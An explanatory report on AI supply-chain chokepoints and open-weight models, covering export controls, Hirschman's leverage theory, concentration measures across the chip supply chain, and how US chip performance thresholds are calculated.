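# AI chokepoints and open models: whether controlling key technologies shapes competition, and how openness affects risk

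## What AI is built from, and what can be withheld

A chokepoint in artificial intelligence (AI) is an input or step that others need and cannot soon replace, and that one firm or state can deny them. The most advanced computer chips are the standard example. Since 2018 the United States has tightened its export rules to restrict China's access to them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. An open-weight model is a finished AI model that its developer has put online for anyone to download, so a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips may still obtain a model that somebody else trained on such chips.

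### Training and running a model

The models discussed here are general-purpose software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then write text, produce computer code, make images or operate a computer. Each is a neural network, which consists of many layers of connected simple processing units. A number called a weight records the strength of each connection. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The model produces an output, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned.

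The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the model on all of it, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model by training it further on selected examples and by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This stage needs less compute (the processing power used to train and run models) but a lot of human labour. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests, and put the system into service.

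Running a trained model (inference) also takes compute. The amount used per reply has risen since developers began to train "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. A developer needs chips for the months of training and then for as long as people use the model. A chip shortage can therefore limit both how capable a model becomes and how many people can use it.

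### The inputs

Building AI takes five inputs: chips, data, algorithms, skilled people and electricity. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Some of the five inputs are much easier for an outsider to withhold than others.

Much of the data comes from the open internet, where any developer can collect it, and developers increasingly add synthetic data generated by software. Electricity is scarce enough that Bengio and colleagues list energy among the constraints that could slow progress before 2030, but most large countries generate their own, so a foreign government has little control over the supply. Skilled people can move between employers and countries, taking their knowledge with them.

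Algorithms, the methods for designing and training models, are even harder to contain. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described software and knowledge about algorithms as non-rival goods, because one developer's use of a method leaves no less of it for others. He also observed that ideas spread through conference papers and through staff and interns who move between laboratories. Better algorithms can partly make up for missing hardware. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, reported in its model card for *Kimi K3* (2026) that design changes had made training and scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in its previous generation. The figure is the company's own, but training is clearly becoming more efficient.

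The chips that matter for AI are graphics processing units and similar processors, which perform many simple calculations at once. Developers have to buy them or rent time on them, and a handful of firms control the supply of the best ones.

### Weights, and open and closed models

Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the size of the published file as 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model or train it further on their own data. This further training, called fine-tuning, costs far less than training from the beginning.

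CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calls a model open-weight if anyone may download its weights and closed if the developer keeps them. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs, and developers vary in how much access they allow. Google gave the public no direct access to its Flamingo model. Midjourney offers its image generator through its own application, Anthropic let programmers send requests to Claude 4 from their own software, and OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5. The weights of a closed model stay on machines that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can monitor use, change the model or cut a customer off. Meta gave up that control over Llama 4 when it published the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

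The press often calls open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets users do nearly anything with it. Most developers of open-weight models publish neither their training code nor their data, and many attach conditions. Moonshot, for example, calls its Kimi K3 model "open weight". The model's licence, Willison reported, requires a company that sells access to AI models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months.

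People who download a large model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. The Kimi K3 weights are far too large for the memory of a home computer's graphics card, and the copy of the model card in Dell's catalogue lists only one compatible server, which uses Nvidia's B300 chips. Most people will use such a model through a company that has the hardware, and that company need not be the developer. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison counted seven providers already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

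Some open-weight models perform close to the best closed ones. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3 ranked third overall in July 2026 on the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis's ranking, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI, whose *Open-weight models* page tracks the gap, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

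### Openness as several choices

A developer can share more than a model's weights. Bostrom wrote that openness is "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions", and he treated source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately because their effects differ. Openness about weights, which came up less often when he wrote, is a seventh dimension.

Moonshot shared several of these in July 2026. It released the weights of its model Kimi K3, a technical report on the science behind it, and some of its code. The code includes programs that speed up one of the model's central calculations, a communication library, and tools for running large numbers of AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Developers decide separately whether to release their training data, and most keep it private. One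 exception is the research collaboration BigScience, which released the training data and code for its language model BLOOM along with the weights, with some restrictions on use.

A developer can reveal a model's capabilities without releasing the model. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental, unreleased system had solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. Outsiders learned how far the company had got but could not run the system. Developers can also be open about their safety methods whether or not they release their models. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights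 of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3.

Goals are the least tangible item. Developers share them by telling outsiders what they intend to build, and perhaps when. In a small example from July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team announced that it would soon publish the weights of Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model it had so far only previewed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, classes goals, forecasts, timelines and the membership of ethics boards as "strategic" information, and papers, data and code as "technical" information.

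These distinctions matter because the items are useful to different people. A technical report mostly helps the few organisations that can afford to train a large model. Weights help anyone with a suitable server, including people who could not have trained the model themselves. An account of safety methods is most useful to other developers and to regulators.

### Export controls and licences

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries, firms or people. Most American exports need no licence, but some do, depending on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, the user and the intended use. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, warns that small shipments, sales to friendly countries and programs sent by e-mail are not automatically exempt.

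Three US departments administer export controls. The State Department licenses munitions, and the Treasury administers restrictions that follow from sanctions. The Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" items, which the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) defines as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. AI chips are dual-use items. Commerce gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, and exercises it through its Bureau of Industry and Security.

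The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a part of the federal regulations, sets out the procedure for reviewing licence applications. Officials look at the item, its intended use, the reliability of every party to the deal and any available intelligence. Within nine days they must approve the application, give notice that they intend to deny it, return it, or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. A department that receives a referral has 30 days to make a recommendation, and if it doesn't respond, the Bureau assumes it has no objection. Disagreements go through a series of committees and can reach the President. The process should take no more than 90 days, though certain steps, such as a check on the foreign buyer, don't count toward that limit. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application.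 It may carry conditions, and the Bureau can revoke it without notice.

A licence requirement means that a sale needs the government's consent as well as the buyer's. Congress asks in the U.S. Code for decisions within about 30 days and forbids any fee, but many exporters report much longer waits. In early 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed senior compliance staff at American technology exporters for its paper *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those who answered the question, 56 per cent reported average waits of more than 180 days; the Bureau's average for 2023 was 38. More than half had lost business or contracts because of delays, and several described customers looking for suppliers outside the reach of US licensing. Firms that sell mainly to China reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for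 the others.

Those numbers may be unreliable because only 31 firms gave substantive answers, they reported on themselves, and the survey reached them through trade associations with a stake in looser rules. But Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* describes the same slowdown from inside the agency, with staff turnover of nearly 20 per cent and about a quarter fewer licences processed. A delay can have about the same effect as a refusal, at least for a buyer who needs the chip this year.

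### Chips and files

All of these controls depend on chips being physical objects. Someone has to manufacture each chip and move it across a border to reach a foreign buyer, and only one company can have it in its data centre at a time. A government that controls a step in this process can decide who gets the chips.

A published weights file has none of these properties. It is non-rival in Bostrom's sense, since the Kimi K3 file is as complete after a million downloads as before the first, and each new copy costs next to nothing. Chinese open models have passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to ministry figures in People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, but they give an idea of how many copies may exist. The developer cannot recall those copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging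 Face and GitHub can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone determined can find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. Export rules can cover software and technology as well as hardware, so a government could in principle require a licence before a developer releases weights, but after the release there is no sale left to license.

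The distinction between the two is not absolute. A company without its own chips can rent time on someone else's over the internet. A closed model's weights can be stolen, and even without a theft, a competitor can copy some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Bengio and colleagues note that about 1,000 examples have been enough in some cases. A downloaded model also still needs chips to run.

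People who work on AI policy disagree about whether withholding inputs changes who leads in AI and how the leaders and those behind them behave. They also disagree about whether publishing models makes the world safer or more dangerous.

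## How control of an input becomes leverage

A supplier has power over a customer who would lose a great deal if deliveries stopped. The economist Albert Hirschman applied this idea to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbours. As Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Hirschman argued that both sides can gain unequally from trade, and that this inequality is a source of power. He was responding to a common view that trade was politically harmless because both sides enter it voluntarily and both gain.

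Suppose a small country sells half of its exports to a large neighbour, and these goods make up 2 per cent of the neighbour's imports. If the trade stops, both sides lose the same volume of business, but the small country has to find new buyers for half of its exports, while the neighbour has to replace only 2 per cent of its imports. Because stopping the trade would hurt the small country more, the neighbour's government can ask for favours without making a threat.

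Hirschman called this the influence effect of trade. In a column on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen describes a related "supply effect", in which a state uses trade to build up stocks and shift its purchases towards reliable partners, leaving it less exposed to foreign pressure. He sees this effect in today's stockpiling of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

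David Baldwin's *Economic Statecraft* (1985) addresses the separate question of whether a government gains by using such power. Baldwin, a political scientist, objected to the habit of calling a sanction a failure whenever the target refuses to give in. A government usually has several aims, such as raising the target's costs and warning third countries. It also has to compare the sanction with the alternatives, including diplomacy, war and doing nothing. By Baldwin's standard, a chip embargo that changed none of China's policies could still count as a success if it slowed China's AI developers without unacceptable harm to the country imposing it, and if no less harmful method would have done the same.

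### Hubs and the law that reaches them

Hirschman studied pairs of countries, while *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines the networks through which money, information and goods move. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs because a new member gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. Eventually, a rival to an established hub has to persuade many members to leave at the same time.

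Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative through which banks send each other instructions for international payments. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a competing system owned by a single New York bank. About 500 firms used it in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The founders designed SWIFT to replace the telex, not as an instrument of foreign policy.

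A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can observe every inmate. It can also shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, uses "weaponized interdependence" for any situation in which a member of a network can use its position to gain leverage in bargaining with the others.

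To gain both powers from a hub, a state needs jurisdiction over it and also the laws and officials to use it. American agencies collected enormous amounts of foreign data from internet companies in the United States, but according to Farrell and Newman the government had no institution that could order those companies to cut other countries off. The SWIFT cooperative is based near Brussels, but the European Union's financial regulation is fragmented, and the EU could direct SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions.

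Farrell and Newman argued against the older, more optimistic view of the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had expected global networks to have many hubs and the inequalities between them to shrink as gaps filled in. Events in finance have so far supported Farrell and Newman, but they concede that some markets fit the older view. Oil, for example, has too many sellers for any one of them to act as a gatekeeper.

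Chip buyers don't benefit directly from a factory's other customers the way banks benefit when other banks join SWIFT. The chip industry is concentrated mostly because each step has a huge fixed cost and requires know-how that comes with long practice. The resulting concentration is similar, though, and export licensing even has a mild panopticon effect, because applicants have to tell the government who their customers are and what those customers want the goods for.

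### What a target will concede

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model the bargaining formally in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*. They define a hegemon as a state that can coordinate threats across many economic relationships, and have the United States and China in mind. The hegemon has no legal authority over a foreign bank or ministry, so compliance is voluntary, and the target complies only if losing access would be worse.

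In a simplified version of the model, V(in) is what the target earns with the hegemon's inputs, V(out) is what it earns without them, and c is the cost of meeting the hegemon's demands. The target complies as long as V(in) − c is at least V(out), so the most the hegemon can extract is c = V(in) − V(out). Threatening several inputs together lowers V(out) more than threatening one, so the model's hegemon always bundles its threats. The paper's example is suspension from the dollar system together with a block on semiconductors.

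*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) shows that a hegemon can widen the gap in two ways. The hegemon can make access more attractive, for instance by subsidising its exporters so that foreigners come to rely on them, or make life without access worse, for instance by discouraging customers from using the target's domestic alternatives. The target's government wants to narrow the gap, so it will spend money on a second-rate domestic supplier to raise V(out), the value of going without access.

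Each additional point of market share adds more to this power than the last. Economists often describe substitution with a formula, also used by Clayton and colleagues, in which the elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily buyers switch between suppliers. Under this formula, losing suppliers who account for a share s of the target's spending on an input multiplies the cost of the same service by (1 − s) raised to the power −1/(σ − 1). If σ is 3, a value chosen here only for illustration, a hegemon with 95 per cent of the market can make the input about 4.5 times as expensive by withdrawing. With 85 per cent the multiple falls to 2.6, and with 75 per cent to 2, so the first ten points of lost share reduce the multiple by more than three times as much as the next ten. If buyers switch more easily (σ = 6), the multiples at 95 and 85 per cent are only 1.8 and 1.5.

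The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand at their old prices. A chip factory at full capacity can't, so a sudden cut-off hurts more at first than calculated here, and less once alternatives have had time to grow.

Control of an input gives leverage only if suppliers are few and the target has no substitute it can bring into use soon. If there are many suppliers, the target will buy elsewhere. A country that would need fifteen years to build its own lithography machines, for example, has no substitute this year. Both conditions follow from the gap between V(in) and V(out).

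The sender also needs legal reach over the supplier. This is simple when the supplier is domestic, but the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, come from the Dutch company ASML. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger use the export of such machines to China to introduce a hegemon's choice between pressuring foreign firms and pressuring their governments. Either way, Washington needs foreign cooperation or a way to compel it.

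Finally, the denial must hurt the target more than the sender. A government that blocks a sale deprives its own companies of revenue and the research it would have paid for. If that loss is large enough, the target will doubt that the threat is serious. These conditions are rarely all met. In their essay on geoeconomics, Clayton and colleagues conclude that most threats are weak and most industries are not strategic, because the hegemon controls too little of the supply or the target can find good substitutes.

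### Measuring concentration

The standard measure of how few the suppliers are is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Competition authorities apply it to firms, but Hirschman devised it to measure the economic power of nations. The calculation squares each supplier's percentage share of the market and adds the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, so a single supplier scores 100² = 10,000. Squaring gives large suppliers most of the weight. A supplier with 90 per cent contributes 90² = 8,100, and the division of the remaining share barely changes the total, which is 8,200 if one rival holds the other 10 per cent and 8,110 if ten rivals hold 1 per cent each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, so 8,100 is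 equivalent to about 1.2 suppliers. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed or collected the index for each layer of the AI supply chain as of July 2026. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into one part. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints the finest circuit patterns, and gallium is a metal used in some semiconductors.

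| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
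| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The models, which get most of the public attention, come from the least concentrated part of the chain. Concentration begins to rise steeply with the hardware. Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share of AI processors, 86 per cent, but that share alone would add about 7,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

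Some of these numbers are much more reliable than others. The gallium figure comes from official production statistics. The model-use figure covers one day on OpenRouter, a single marketplace for access to models, and the cloud computing figure uses revenue as a stand-in for installed computing capacity. The memory and packaging figures are market researchers' estimates, which change from quarter to quarter. Akimitsu labels the weaker figures as proxies. The index also omits the squared shares of small suppliers that the sources group together, so the true scores are slightly higher.

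A second caution is that market shares depend on how the market is defined. If the definition is too narrow, almost any product has a monopolist, and if it is too broad, it hides real bottlenecks. Akimitsu defends narrow definitions for the hardware layers because a chipmaker can't replace one step with another. This argument is persuasive for lithography but less so for packaging. The 90 per cent figure is TSMC's share of one packaging technology, and whether that makes it a bottleneck depends on how well other methods could do the same job.

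Concentration also depends on whether it is measured by company or by country. The development of frontier models scores around 500 by company. It scored 5,539 by country in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. A competition authority would look at the company figure, while a foreign ministry worried about being cut off would look at the country figure.

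Even an accurate HHI measures only part of what makes an input a chokepoint. ASML would score 10,000 whichever government had authority over it, and whether a competitor needed two years or twenty to catch up. A government can use the HHI to find possible chokepoints, but judging whether they provide any leverage requires legal and engineering analysis.

### Why the threat is loss of supply

For most of the materials in a chip, controlling the supply of one doesn't give its owner the power to make AI expensive, because the material makes up so little of the chip's cost. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage.

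In an invented example, a chip costs 1,000 dollars to make and contains one dollar's worth of some metal, so θ, the metal's share of the cost, is 0.1 per cent. If the metal doubles in price, the chip costs 1,001 dollars, a rise of 0.1 per cent. If the metal becomes ten times as expensive, the chip costs 1,009 dollars. But if the manufacturer can't get the metal at any price and has no substitute, it loses a product worth 1,000 dollars because it lacks one dollar's worth of material. Akimitsu concludes that the danger from a mineral with concentrated supply is losing that supply.

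Because the metal is such a small share of the manufacturer's costs, the sender gives up only one dollar of sales to stop a thousand dollars of production. The small share also helps a target that plans ahead, because it can protect itself by stockpiling. A year's stock of the metal would cost the manufacturer about 0.1 per cent of its annual production costs, plus storage.

Denying a buyer finished AI chips costs the seller more than denying them gallium, and is harder for the buyer to prepare for. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre. At that share, doubling server prices would raise the cost of the data centre by 60 per cent, so high prices hurt a buyer well before supply runs out. Stockpiling chips is expensive, and the stock loses value as better chips appear. A seller that refuses to sell also gives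 up substantial revenue.

### Compute, data and ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than AI's other inputs. As Akimitsu summarizes them, compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated.

Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes a great deal of equipment and electricity. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that the largest training run possible in 2030 might use tens of millions of chips of the kind then current and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Compute is excludable because a chip in one company's data centre cannot also be in another's. It is quantifiable because inspectors can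 count chips and engineers can measure their speed. Data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, have these properties to a lesser degree.

Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, compared the concentration of AI hardware production with that of the equipment governments already control to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates those controls, lists dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. If governments can control centrifuge parts at all, they should find chips easier to control. But the comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of controlling chips, because a state that wants nuclear weapons needs only a modest amount of material, while companies sell AI chips by the million for ordinary commercial use.

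These advantages depend on how developers train their models. Belfield assumed that the best models would keep needing more and more compute in one place. He said the case for his proposals would be much weaker if that changed, for example through big gains in algorithms or through distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model. More efficient methods also make chip counts harder to interpret. With the gain Moonshot reported for Kimi K3, the same chips can do the work of about two and a half times as many.

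Distributed training is especially hard to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a state could hide a large training run by spreading it over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They advise governments to follow the chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a building is easy to disguise. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if states let them in. Chips that report their own location would need better protection against tampering, since anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

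### How leverage wears away

A government that uses a chokepoint gives everyone who depends on the input a reason to find alternatives. The target can run down its stocks while it looks for other sellers, redesign its products to use less of the input, and pay domestic firms to make it. Customers in other countries will also wonder whether they might be cut off next, and may prefer a supplier that the government can't control, even if its product is a little worse.

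Russia took several of these steps after it seized Crimea in 2014 and Western governments imposed sanctions. It built up its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much heavier financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. The Russian alternative was far smaller than the Western system, but a small alternative is enough to remove much of the pressure. They estimate that the United States would lose a disproportionate share of its financial power as a Chinese competitor grew from 1 to 10 per cent of the market, and that each further gain would reduce that power by less.

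Threats can have this effect too. Farrell and Newman report that when the United States first moved to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, Beijing appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers altogether. Clayton and colleagues later used language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by doing more research and development at home. That research may not produce substitutes, since many such attempts fail.

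How quickly leverage fades depends on what the target has to build to replace the input. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing alumina and zinc plants could yield five times current world production if their owners added the equipment to recover it. Since China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023, companies in six countries have announced projects to recover it this way. For other minerals, a new mine takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first output. Advanced lithography has only one supplier in the world, so it is probably among the slowest inputs to replace.

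The supplier can also undercut new competitors by selling at low prices. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. That history makes investors reluctant to finance a refinery that the dominant producer could bankrupt by cutting its price. Akimitsu therefore favours guaranteed purchases or a price floor for newcomers. Without such support, a supplier that resumes deliveries at a low price may recover much of the buyers' dependence that it put at risk by interrupting supply.

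The United States would lose much more if its allies left the networks it controls than if any adversary did. China and Russia have strong reasons to leave, but Farrell and Newman argue that European states are more likely to hold important hubs themselves or to be able to build credible replacements. European states have mostly accepted American pressure because they benefit from the system, and they might leave if they came to see it as abusive.

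### Using a chokepoint or keeping it

A government with a chokepoint can deny the input now, or keep selling it and hold the threat in reserve. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* gives a formal argument for restraint. In its simplest version, each country expects the hegemon to exploit its dependence, so each subsidises a domestic alternative and restricts the hegemon's product as far as it can. The hegemon ends up with no customers to threaten. All sides do better if the hegemon commits in advance to limiting its demands, for instance by submitting to the rules of an international organisation. The other countries then stay in its network, and it keeps some power over them.

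That argument applies to a hegemon that wants concessions, but a state may instead fear the rival's capability. If Washington believes that a rival with the best AI would be dangerous whatever it promised, it has no concession to demand in exchange for chips, and each year of sales adds to the danger. Waiting also makes less sense once the target has decided to become independent, because the chokepoint will then lose its value whether or not anyone uses it. The case for early use is strongest when delaying a rival by a few years matters a great deal, as many American supporters of chip controls believe it does for AI. If they are wrong, the United States will have given up its leverage for little benefit.

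During the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried for decades to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. In 1949 the United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which was based in Paris and came to include Japan, nearly all of NATO and eventually Australia. CoCom had no treaty, but its members agreed unanimously on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods to withhold, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception.

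The allies argued from the beginning about how long the lists should be. The United States wanted to hold back the Soviet economy as a whole, while West European governments, which had more trade to lose, wanted to stop only what would clearly help the Soviet military. In 1954 the Europeans won deep cuts to the lists. Shorter lists denied the Soviet Union less, but they probably kept the arrangement from collapsing, since any member could leave.

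CoCom's embargo gave up most of the bargaining value of Western technology. Moscow expected to go without the best computers however it behaved, so a threat to withhold them had little force. In return, the West delayed Soviet computing. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to build a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360, and their industry spent the following years copying designs that IBM was already replacing. It is hard to say how much of the lag the embargo caused, because Soviet factories also had their own problems making reliable electronics. Some companies also violated the embargo. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment suitable for making quieter submarine propellers, and the sale became public only in 1987.

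The members used the controls on China more for bargaining. They loosened these controls in the mid-1980s, when Western governments saw Beijing as a counterweight to Moscow, and stopped loosening them after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

The sharpest quarrel inside the alliance came when the United States went beyond what CoCom had agreed. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to obstruct a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. It barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign firms that used American technology under licence, from supplying equipment for the pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed their companies in carrying out the contracts anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban that November. CoCom lasted until 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which took over much of its work in 1996 and includes Russia, lets each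 member decide for itself what to sell.

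## How the controls on chips and chipmaking machines work

The United States controls AI chips under its own law and then persuades or compels other governments and foreign companies to cooperate. AI chips have no equivalent of CoCom, whose members agreed unanimously on what to withhold. The central U.S. document is the Commerce Control List, which gives every item a five-character code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, 4A090 covers computers that contain them, and 3B001 covers machines for making chips.

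The entries describe goods by what they can do, so renaming a product doesn't exempt it. One line of 3B001, as reproduced in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*, covers equipment that can grow a layer of any material other than silicon, with the layer's thickness varying by less than 2.5 per cent over a stated distance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the basic licence requirements for AI chips. Sellers need a licence for countries that raise national security or missile concerns and for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. They do not need one for close partners. Officials presume approval for most of the countries that require a licence, but they presume denial for the embargoed ones and usually refuse. They also presume denial for a company whose parent is based in an embargoed country, even if the company is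 in Malaysia or Germany. The requirements apply to anyone who exports a chip, ships it from one foreign country to another, or passes it to someone else within a country.

### Calculating the threshold

The regulations measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which depends on its MacTOPS and bit length. Most AI calculations consist of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of these combined steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number.

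TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so the speed on a data sheet already equals 2 × MacTOPS, and multiplying it by the bit length gives the TPP. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP (624 × 8). If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one applies. Data sheets often list a doubled speed for calculations in which the chip skips zeros, but the regulations use the ordinary speed.

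The table applies the formula to Nvidia's specifications for the server versions of five chips.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Above the 2022 threshold? | Above the 2023 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
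| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 (calculated the same way as TPP, a name the rule did not yet use) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Officials included the link speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The A100 slightly exceeded the first threshold and exactly met the second.

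Nvidia then made the H800 for the Chinese market. It had the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the limit, but a link of only 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. Slower links hinder training, but programmers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link condition, and from 17 November any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the H800, needed a licence for sale to China.

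The 2023 rule also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have got around the limit by combining many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. A second tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

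Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400, and with an area of 814 square millimetres its density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. But TPP measures only arithmetic. To write each word of a reply, a language model has to read a large part of its weights from memory, and the chip's processors often wait for the data. The H20 reads memory faster than the H100, so although it is poor for training, it is rather good for running models, a use that became more important once developers began to sell reasoning models.

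### Reaching foreign factories

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and many go to customers without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings such shipments under American law. It applies to a foreign-made chip that meets the description in the control list and is going to a destination or company within the rule's scope. The maker must also have used listed American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment was made using such technology.

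Nearly every advanced chip meets the technology condition. Chip designers rely on software from Synopsys and Cadence, and factories use tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all of which are American companies. In 2020 the US government used a version of the rule to stop TSMC from making processors for the Chinese company Huawei. In May 2025 the Bureau went further, warning that companies using Huawei's own Ascend AI chips might be breaking American law, because Huawei had probably needed American technology to produce the chips.

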